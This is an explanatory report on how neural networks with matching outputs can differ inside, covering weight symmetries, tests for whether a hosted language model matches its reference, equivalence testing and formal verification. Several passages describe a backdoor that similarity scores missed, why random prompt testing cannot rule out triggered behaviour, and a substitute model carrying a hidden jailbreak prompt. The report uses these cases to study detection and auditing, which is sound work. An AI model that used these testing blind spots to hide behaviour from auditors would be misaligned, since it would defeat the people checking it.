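# Measuring Hidden Differences Between Neural Networks That Behave Alike

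## What can differ between two networks that give the same outputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the output the network gives for each input. Many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so two networks can do equally well on every test and still differ inside. This difference may have no effect while the networks stay unchanged. But developers train finished networks further on new data, round their weights to save memory, or delete parts to make them faster, and two networks that matched before such a change can give different outputs afterwards. A latent difference is a difference in weights or internal activity that does not show in current outputs but can show after the network changes. Latent differences matter to anyone who has tested one network for safety and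 wants the result to hold for a second network or for a later version of the first.

### Weights, representations and training

In the simplest kind of network, each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias, counted below as a weight), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The units are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The pattern of activity an input produces in a hidden layer is the network's representation of that input.

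The word "function" refers only to which output a network gives for each input. The weights determine both the function and the representations but cannot be uniquely recovered from them, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing networks.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from an already trained network. Because gradient steps act on the weights, two networks that compute the same function with different weights can respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

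### What counts as the same behavior

The strictest standard is functional equivalence, which *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) defines as producing the same output for every input in a stated input space. The choice of space matters because if a network only ever receives positive numbers, any weight that affects the output only for negative numbers can take any value.

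A mathematician can prove this kind of equality when one network comes from the other by a known transformation. Otherwise, researchers have to test it on a sample of inputs. In *GENNI*, a tool for picturing sets of equivalent weights, Lengyel, Highnam and colleagues (2020) define the distance between two networks as an integral over all inputs. In practice, they compute an average squared difference over a finite sample and accept two settings as equivalent when it falls below a tolerance (0.0025 in one of their plots), which is a much weaker condition than equality on every input.

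Most comparisons establish only that two networks agree on a test set. A network that outputs x and a network that outputs x + max(0, x − 3) agree on every input up to 3, so tests below 3 cannot distinguish them. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) set out which kinds of sameness imply others. Networks that agree on all inputs must agree on any batch of data, but networks that agree on one batch may differ on the next. A backdoor can therefore go unnoticed when the test data doesn't include its trigger. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on house numbers to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner of a picture. Similarity scores that they computed on images without the diamond did not detect the change.

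Language models can be held to a looser standard, statistical closeness. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the user sees a token drawn at random according to those probabilities. Two models are statistically close when their probabilities differ so little that a given number of draws, on given prompts, is not enough to tell them apart.

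Two networks with nearly the same outputs seem able to differ more internally than two networks with exactly the same outputs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard technical assumptions, models with exactly equivalent behavior have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible affine map, meaning a reversible linear transformation plus a shift. But Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, cites a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that models with nearly identical output distributions need not have nearby representations, even after allowing for such maps.

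Equal average scores are an even weaker form of similarity. Two models that both answer 90% of a benchmark correctly may fail on different questions, so this report does not treat equal accuracy as the same behavior. It calls two models "behaviorally indistinguishable" when a stated set of tests, on stated inputs, cannot tell their outputs apart.

### Changes to the weights that keep the function

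Weight symmetries are changes to the weights that leave the network's function exactly the same, whatever the values of the weights. The most general one is permutation. If two units in a hidden layer are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. This works for any network whose hidden units share an activation function. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same function.

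Whether a unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output depends on the activation function. With ReLU, multiplying all the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Tanh does not allow this, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged. Shen notes that the sigmoid activation function has neither property in this simple form and allows only permutations. Permutations and sign flips produce copies of a network at separate points in weight space, while rescaling produces a continuous curve of copies. Lengyel and colleagues found the expected 1/α curve when they searched the weight space of a ReLU network with four weights.

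Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow the weights to change in many more ways than this without changing the outputs. An attention head, the component that relates one token to another, computes a "query" and a "key" for each token and uses only their product. Multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix therefore leaves every output the same if the inverse is applied to the key weights in the matching way. Whole heads can also be reordered. In many models, the entire hidden state can even be rotated, as long as the neighboring weights undo the rotation.

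Engineers deliberately change a network's weights without changing its function, because quantization, which stores weights or activity at lower precision, often works better after such a transformation. Methods such as *FPTQuant* (2025) use this approach. Compression therefore commonly produces two copies of one model with the same function but very different weights.

### Matches that no standard symmetry explains

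Two networks can also compute the same function even when no combination of reordering, rescaling and sign-flipping turns one into the other. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the simplest cases, which depend on the particular values of the weights. If a ReLU unit is inactive on every input, its outgoing weights can be anything. If two hidden units are identical, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

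*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes subtler ways for weights to differ without changing the outputs. Two units in neighboring layers may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may discard detail that earlier layers computed, so changes to the weights that affect only that detail don't reach the output. The activity in a hidden layer may also occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the available space, so the next layer's weights can change in some ways without affecting the output.

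To see how common this is, they drew 5,000 random settings of the weights for each of several small architectures and counted the independent ways small weight changes could alter the function. The maximum count suggests that a network has no hidden symmetries. At depth 4, with layers 5, 10 and 15 units wide, 25%, 48% and 66% of the networks reached it. At depth 6, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. The share rose with width and fell with depth. Because these networks were tiny and untrained, we can infer little about a language model from them, except that the extra freedom is not a rare accident.

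*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) fully describes the symmetries of three-layer "bottleneck" networks with typical weights, and gives a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function. The question is mostly open for deeper networks. The paper also constructs networks in which each pair of neighboring layers, taken alone, has only the standard symmetries but the whole network has more, so a layer-by-layer check would miss the extra ones.

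Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a more visible case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They started with a small network that draws a skull by taking the coordinates of each pixel and outputting its color. Visitors to a website had bred this network over many generations by picking images they liked. Kumar and colleagues then gave the same architecture fresh random weights and trained it by gradient descent until its image looked identical to the original.

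The hidden units look very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, while the trained network's hidden layers are a patchwork, with symmetry only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights, the bred network's skull opened its mouth or winked, and the trained network's skull became distorted. Rotating the hidden activity into other coordinates did not make the trained network look any tidier. The researchers chose the printed examples themselves, though they also published the complete set, and a single picture is a toy case. Still, it clearly shows that two networks can match on every input anyone cares about and yet respond differently when their weights change.

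### A worked example with two weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has one input, one hidden unit and no activation function. The hidden activity is a·x and the output is b·a·x. Network A has a = 1 and b = 1, and network B has a = 10 and b = 0.1. B is A with the hidden activity multiplied by ten and the output weight divided by ten, so both output exactly x on every input.

The first difference is in the curvature of the loss. Both networks have zero squared loss, ½(f − y)², on the single example x = 1, y = 1, where f is the output and y the target. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, a² + b² and 0, measure how sharply the loss rises in the corresponding directions in weight space. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which one weight grows and the other shrinks, keeping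 their product constant. The larger eigenvalue is 2 for A and 100.01 for B.

The two networks also respond differently to fine-tuning. If the target changes to 2, one gradient step of size 0.01 adds 0.01·b to a and 0.01·a to b. In A, both weights become 1.01, and the output at x = 1 is 1.0201. In B, the weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and the output is 2.0002. A has moved 2% of the way to the new target, while B has moved all the way. Curvature again explains the difference, because to a first approximation the output changes by the step size times the error times (a² + b²).

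Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight changes the output by about 0.1·√(a² + b²), which is 0.14 for A and 1.0 for B. If the noise is proportional to each weight, for example 10% of it, both outputs change by about 0.14, because the percentage change in a product depends only on the percentage changes in its factors. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.25 leaves A unchanged, but it turns B's weight of 0.1 into 0, so B outputs 0 for every input.

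We can still compare the networks' hidden layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two representations from 0 to 1 based on which inputs are similar in each. When each network has one hidden unit, the usual linear version of CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activities. The activities here are x and 10x, so the score is 1, a perfect match.

A third network, C, shows the opposite disagreement. C is A plus a second hidden unit whose activity is 10x² and whose outgoing weight is 0. This unit has no effect on the output, so C also outputs x on every input. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, CKA between A and C is only 0.03, because the second unit's large activity outweighs the activity that the output depends on.

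| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x | x | x |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 102 |
| Output at x = 1 after one gradient step toward 2 | 1.0201 | 2.0002 | 2.0201 |
| Output change from noise of 0.1 per weight | 0.14 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output change from 10% noise | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Output at x = 1 after rounding to 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CKA with A | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

C is a small version of a construction by Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They took small ReLU networks that solve XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), added a unit with no outgoing effect, duplicated it and scaled it up. The resulting networks computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated representations.

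The silent unit can still affect what the network learns. The gradient step in the example raises its outgoing weight from 0 to 0.1, so C's output now includes an x² term. At x = −1, where neither network was trained, A now gives −1.02 and C gives −0.02.

### Why the measurements disagree

Every row of the table is correct, but each measurement gives the same value for some networks that differ, and which networks those are depends on the measurement. CKA doesn't depend on overall scale, so it is the same for A and B. Proportional noise doesn't depend on scale either, and it leaves weights that are exactly zero unchanged, so even C gets the same value as A. The Hessian eigenvalue does depend on scale, but it is the same for B, which breaks under rounding, and C, which does not.

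Whether the scale of the weights should count depends on what will be done with the network. If it will be trained with plain gradient descent, a² + b² is the right measure. Many language models are instead trained with Adam, an optimizer whose first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A first Adam step of 0.01 takes A to 1.0201 and B to 1.1011, so the two differ much less than they would under gradient descent. The scale of the weights doesn't matter if the question is only about the function the network computes.

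Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows how this confusion can affect real models. Engineers often decide which attention heads to prune, or delete, by the size of their gradients. Kim multiplied each head's query weights by a factor c and its key weights by 1/c, confirmed that every prediction stayed the same, and ranked the heads by gradient size again. Across 66 audits of text classifiers, the median overlap between the old and new top three heads was one in three. In the most extreme pruning case, on an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, Kim pruned 22 heads from each version, and four of the 22 differed between the versions. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about what guessing would give.

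That is the largest gap in 14 such audits, and Kim chose the rescaling factors. Eight public models Kim examined needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired weights, so ordinary training should not be expected to produce a tenfold mismatch like B's. Still, even the mildest rescalings in the study changed some rankings. In the two-weight example, balancing the paired weights turns B back into A. Doing this before measuring made the two versions agree in every audit.

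Measurements of representations have the same weakness. Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates of five language models without changing their functions. One standard method for counting the important dimensions of a representation gave a different count in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, while scores designed to be unaffected by rotation did not change. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for comparisons of weights. When three 7-billion-parameter models were rescaled and permuted, the paper's own similarity score stayed at 1, while a competing score fell substantially.

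Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a single measurement that avoids these problems. It should not depend on the choice of test data, should not change under weight symmetries, and should take little enough computation to use on large models. They have one, but it works only for networks with a special multiplicative design, and they think there is probably no such measurement for ordinary networks.

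The remaining measurements are all partial. Output tests measure only the function, and only on the inputs tested. Similarity scores for representations compare what the hidden layers do with those inputs, including activity that has no effect on the output, as in C. Curvature depends on the scale of the weights even where that scale doesn't affect the function, which is the usual objection to raw sharpness as a measure. Estimates of the size of the low-loss region measure how far the weights can move before the loss exceeds a small tolerance. The strip of weights within that tolerance is about seven times narrower around B than around A, but as the tolerance decreases, both strips narrow at the same rate, so only the width distinguishes the two networks. Perturbation sweeps, compression sweeps and controlled fine-tuning (training both networks further on the same data with the same settings)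 test the effect of a change directly rather than through a proxy, but they reveal only the differences that the chosen change brings out.

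## How far can output testing show that two models are the same?

The obvious first test for hidden differences between two models is to give both the same prompts and check whether their replies match word for word. However, two copies of a language model can give different replies even when their weights are identical.

The same model can give different replies to the same prompt, partly because of random sampling. Greedy decoding removes that randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the replies still vary because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, since each sum rounds back down, while adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. On a graphics chip, the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens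 are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply continues from a different word.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, running on one piece of software, gave 80 different replies to the same prompt across 1,000 runs with greedy decoding. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding to compare commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, and the outputs never matched exactly.

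### Comparing samples of replies

Researchers therefore compare distributions of replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) draw a sample of replies from each model and test whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. In their main experiments, they asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and kept up to 50 tokens of each reply. They collected an average of ten replies per snippet, or 250 per model.

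The test measures how far apart two samples are using a string kernel, which scores the similarity of two texts. This kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two. If the models behave alike, replies from different samples are about as similar as replies from the same sample, and the MMD is close to zero.

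Even when two models are the same, the MMD between samples of their replies is rarely exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance can produce. One way is to pool all the replies, split them at random into two new groups, recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. Shuffling mixes the two models' replies, so the recomputed values show what to expect if the models don't differ. If fewer than 5% of them reach the observed value, the tester concludes that the models differ. Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh samples from the reference model instead, and confirmed that shuffling gave the same trends.

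The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. At ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, but much lower against versions that merely stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, it flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

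The choice of kernel limits which differences the test can find. For example, one model might always reply "A A" or "B B", with equal probability, and another "A B" or "B A", also with equal probability. The two models never give the same reply, but both use A and B equally often at each position. If the kernel counts matching positions, two replies match at one position on average, whether they come from the same model or different ones, so the MMD is exactly zero. Other kernels would separate these models with enough data. The simplest counts only identical replies, but a small sample of long texts may contain none.

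### Ranking one reply among many

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the target model, but also needs a local copy of the reference model. For each of 100 prompts from real user conversations, the researchers draw one reply from the target and 100 from the reference. They score every reply by ranking each of its tokens among the reference model's predictions for that position, then averaging the logarithms of the ranks. A reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and replies with less likely tokens score higher.

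Next they compute the fraction of the 100 reference replies that score below the target's reply, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, the target's reply is one more draw from the reference, so this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the target tends to pick more surprising tokens, the fractions bunch toward 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how unevenly the fractions are spread. It sorts the n fractions and compares the i-th one with (2i − 1)/(2n), its value if they were evenly spaced. It then adds up the squared differences and a small constant, 1/(12n).

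Zhu and colleagues imitated a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. They varied the substitute's share of the replies from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. Both tests used 100 queries to the target.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
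| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests allow a 5% false alarm rate, so a score of 0.049 is about what chance alone would produce. Cruder changes were easy to detect. The rank-based test scored above 0.85 in all six cases where the substitute was the same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt (an instruction to ignore its safety training).

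Cai and colleagues also found that the MMD test was weak at detecting quantization. On smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. It did better on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who used nearly the same prompts and settings and reported good power against 8-bit versions. The table, which is based on fewer queries, is closer to Cai and colleagues' results.

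Other output tests did no better. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell quantized models from their originals, but accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. The same kind of classifier reaches about 98% on models from different families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%. So several published tests can fail to distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy, even though nearly every weight has changed slightly.

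The tests can also report a difference between identical models. Cai and colleagues note that MMD values between copies of one model can be quite large when different inference software runs them, even with a reputable provider. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test rejected a hosted Mistral model in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every character by one position, a difference unrelated to the model's weights. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%.

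### Fixing the random seed

A model's output probabilities give more information than the words sampled from them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes detecting changes to a model from the probabilities of a single output token on one short prompt, since fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all the weights. But numerical noise makes these probabilities vary between runs of the same model. If two models differ by less than this variation, testers can detect the difference, if at all, only as a small shift in the average over many outputs.

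Karvonen and colleagues lower this floor by removing the randomness of sampling. Most inference software picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the random sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the noise, run the reference model on the same text and work out which token it would have picked. If the provider's token is different, the verifier records how far its total fell below the highest. More than 98% of tokens match, and most of the mismatches are near-ties.

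The verifier then averages these shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest setups produce on different chips and configurations. This separated 4-bit versions from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. When only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits, detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The seed-based check also withstood a simple attack, in which Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's sampling temperature until its replies were, on average, exactly as probable under the reference model as honest replies. A detector based on that average then performed near chance.

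Someone still has to decide which setups count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, a second software library differed from the first by about as much as the 8-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main baseline. Even then, their standard score could not detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 because of the remaining variation between chips. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

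Seed matching is suited to checking a copy that is supposed to be the same model. Separately trained networks give somewhat different probabilities almost everywhere, so they would fail the check even if they behaved alike for practical purposes. For such pairs, the tester has to compare distributions of replies, or a relevant property of the replies, such as how often each model refuses a request.

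### From "no difference found" to "equivalent"

All of these tests assume that the models are the same and look for evidence that they differ. A model can therefore pass either because it is the same or because the test was too weak, and a tester who wants a pass can collect less data. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, also point out that no two real distributions are perfectly equal, so an ordinary test will reject any pair if it has enough data.

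Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are the same. The tester sets a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter, and assumes that the real difference is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. The simplest version is called two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the data rule out the first model's rate being higher than the second's by the margin or more, and the other checks whether they rule out its being lower by that much. The models count as equivalent only if the data rule out both.

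Suppose two models each refuse 5% of the prompts in separate random samples, and the margin is one percentage point. With 1,000 prompts per model, the 90% confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.6 points. An ordinary test finds no difference, but the equivalence test fails because the gap could still be larger than the margin. With 10,000 prompts per model, the interval shrinks to about ±0.5 points and both one-sided tests succeed. If the true gap were 0.1 points and each model answered a million prompts, an ordinary test would usually find a difference, while the equivalence test would correctly show that the gap is within the margin.

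The two one-sided tests procedure often has low power, and it compares only a single number. Liu and Gandy extend the idea to whole distributions by testing whether the MMD is below a margin. One version uses a normal approximation and can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. The other resamples the data, which controls this error, but it has less power.

A safe margin on the MMD is hard to determine. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between the MMD of two services and the gap in their coding accuracy. On their scale, one provider's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 away from the published weights, about as far from them as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. Liu and Gandy suggest deriving the margin from the statistical power the tester wants, but that gives the smallest difference the data can rule out, which may be larger than the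 smallest difference that matters. A margin for safety has to be based on something other than the statistics, such as an estimate of harm or a legal criterion for when two models are similar.

### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Random testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 random prompts and sees no failures, where a failure might be a dangerous reply the other model would not have given. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.03%. In general, when no failures appear, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, which statisticians call the rule of three.

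A rate of 0.03% means 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 300,000. To lower the bound to one failure per billion uses, the tester would need about three billion prompts without a failure. If the true rate were one in 10,000, or 100,000 failures in a billion uses, a test of 10,000 prompts would still find no failures 37% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. The bound does not apply when someone who knows a backdoor's trigger uses it every time. This is a practical problem, because researchers have built models with hidden behaviors that testing with prompts did not distinguish from control models.

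### What a proof can cover

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving a statement about every input in a region. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies two such statements. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs always differ by less than ε, and Top-1 equivalent if they always predict the same class. Neither implies the other. For example, outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are very close but give different classes.

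A verifier passes the whole region through both networks at once and bounds how far apart their activations can be at each layer. For the earlier pair x and x + max(0, x − 3), on inputs from −1 to 3, the quantity inside the ReLU lies between −4 and 0. The ReLU therefore outputs 0, which proves that the two networks match on that interval. When the quantity can be either positive or negative, the verifier replaces the ReLU's bent line with a simpler shape that contains it. The proof stays valid, but the bounds become looser, and these errors add up over the layers. If the final bound is too loose to be conclusive, the verifier splits the region into pieces and checks each one.

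The number of pieces can grow very large. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking Top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as others had shown for ε-equivalence, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. In tests comparing small handwritten-digit networks with pruned versions, their tool, VeryDiff, proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, while the best general-purpose verifier did so in 175. But VeryDiff's advantage can shrink as the weights of the two networks move apart, so it suits a network and its compressed copy better than two networks trained separately.

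Proving Top-1 equivalence over a large region is usually impossible because pruning changes some answers. Teuber and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker statement that covers only inputs on which the original network is confident. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this weaker statement in 77 cases and the general-purpose verifier proved it in 18.

Verification in 2026 is still far from handling language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that mostly concern a single network. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, and some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have two or three layers, under 80,000 weights and about 60% accuracy, because the benchmark's organizers had to shrink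 them to make verification feasible. The language benchmark uses a classifier of about 4,000 weights that receives sentences already converted into 30 numbers. A new version of the competition's specification language can express questions about several networks at once, which the old one could not.

Reasoning about two runs together remains difficult even when both use the same small network. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check whether similar inputs always give similar outputs. They reduce false alarms by splitting the problem into cases based on the difference between the two runs, but their method can still fail to reach an answer.

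The difficulty of a proof also depends on the network's weights, not only on the function it computes. One of the competition's benchmarks uses Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but its properties are harder to verify. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because an input very close to a boundary can violate a property in one piece of software and satisfy it in another. Verifiers that model rounding are much weaker. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the share of problems solved fell below 10% when the problems involved whole networks.

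Two papers offer only part of the guarantee. *SimCert* (2026) certifies that a compressed network behaves like its original with a stated probability. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) is meant for full-size models, but it checks whether two programs carry out the same computation for one model. This would help settle disputes about inference software, but it does not compare different sets of weights.

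## Do networks with the same outputs have the same internal representations?

Output tests and proofs compare only the networks' outputs. In the earlier two-weight example, networks A and C had identical outputs, but the similarity score between their hidden layers was very low. C was an artificial case, with a silent unit added to make its hidden layer different. Whether ordinary networks differ this much depends on how much their hidden layers can vary without changing the outputs, and how much of that variation occurs in training.

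### How free the hidden layer is in a linear network

Even the simplest networks can produce the same outputs from different internal representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activity, and a matrix W₂ turns that activity into the output, W₂W₁x. Because only the product of the two matrices affects the output, multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse changes the hidden activity but not the output. A continuous family of weights therefore reaches the lowest possible training loss, and Braun and colleagues derive an exact formula for every member of this family.

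Most of these solutions have nearly arbitrary hidden representations. W₁ has to pass on the information required for the task, but it can stretch that information in any way that W₂ can undo. It can also pass on irrelevant details of the input, as long as W₂ cancels them. To demonstrate this, the researchers used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and found optimal weights for which the items' hidden representations trace the shape of an elephant.

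Two parts of the family are much more constrained. One contains the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the other contains those with the smallest sum of squared hidden activity on the training inputs plus squared output weights. Within each part, all solutions have the same representations up to rotation or reflection, so the similarity between any two inputs' representations is the same in every solution. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific because the training data alone determine the similarities. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy also have similar hidden activity. But the similarities generally differ between the two parts, so two networks with the same function can have different similarities even when both have task-specific representations.

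Noise in the weights could push a network into one of these parts. With suitably scaled noise in each layer, the expected loss rises in proportion to the squared hidden activity plus the squared output weights. The same sum defines one of the constrained parts, so the networks that best withstand weight noise must have task-specific representations. In the two-weight example, with the single training input x = 1, the sum is a² + b². It is 2 for A, the smallest value possible when ab = 1, and 100.01 for B. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, because it raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to the squared size of W₂W₁, which is the same for all networks that compute the same function. Accuracy on new data doesn't either, because it too depends only on the function.

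The theory covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found that a ReLU network's hidden activity can also change while its predictions stay the same. They took a network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits and changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class on the training set. They also rescaled units, duplicated them and added silent ones, all of which leave the function exactly the same. When they added noise to the weights, all three altered versions lost accuracy faster than the original.

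The original network started from small random weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. Penalties on large weights may have the same effect. Ordinary training may therefore produce a much narrower range of representations than the theory allows, but testing outputs cannot show whether training had this effect on a particular network.

### When the outputs are only nearly the same

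Two real models rarely give exactly the same output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much these probabilities differ. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first model, of the logarithm of the first model's probability for the output divided by the second model's. The divergence is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models with the same final step as most classifiers and language models. The last hidden layer represents the input as a vector, each label or token has its own vector, and a larger dot product between the two makes that label or token more probable. As noted earlier, exactly equal outputs guarantee, under standard assumptions, that the final representations match up to a linear map.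 Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between the outputs does not guarantee this. However small the limit on the divergence, two models can satisfy it and still have representations that are far from matching under any linear map.

The proof constructs such a pair. In the first model, each input's representation is closest in direction to the vector for its most probable label. The second model has the same directions shuffled among the labels, with each input's representation moved along with its label. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models almost certain of the same answers, so the divergence shrinks toward 0, but the representations don't change. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the representations, which has a maximum of 1, never rose above 0.001.

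Suppose, for example, that one model gives a photo the probabilities 99.9% cat, 0.0999% dog and 0.0001% truck, and another model swaps the probabilities for dog and truck. The first model represents the photo as much more like a dog than a truck, and the second does the opposite. The KL divergence is still only about 0.007, because it weights the disagreement on each label by the first model's probability for that label, and samples from that model would be "dog" only about once in a thousand draws.

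Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models' outputs that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. It compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability, so a very unlikely label counts as much as a likely one. For each label, it rescales the log-probabilities by how much they vary, subtracts one model's from the other's, and takes the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. It then does the same for each input, across labels. Apart from two minor terms, the distance is the largest of these results. If the distance is at most ε, the mismatch between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation.

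This guarantee is weak in practice. The mismatch can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00012 for a representation with 4,096 dimensions. Applying the theorem also requires the log-probabilities of all labels but one.

To see whether ordinary training produces mismatched pairs, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They limited the final representation to two numbers so they could plot it. Two training runs reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships in one and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The average canonical correlation was 0.55. Training had rearranged the clusters much as the proof does. But the KL divergence between these models was about 1.13, so they are not an example of nearly equal outputs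 with different representations, and the bound was uninformative for them too.

Larger networks with similar outputs may be less likely to have different internal representations. On a synthetic task, the researchers trained 20 networks at each of several widths and kept those with over 90% accuracy. As the hidden layers grew from 16 to 256 units, the networks' output distributions became closer under the new distance, and their representations became more similar.

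### Two ways to draw the same picture

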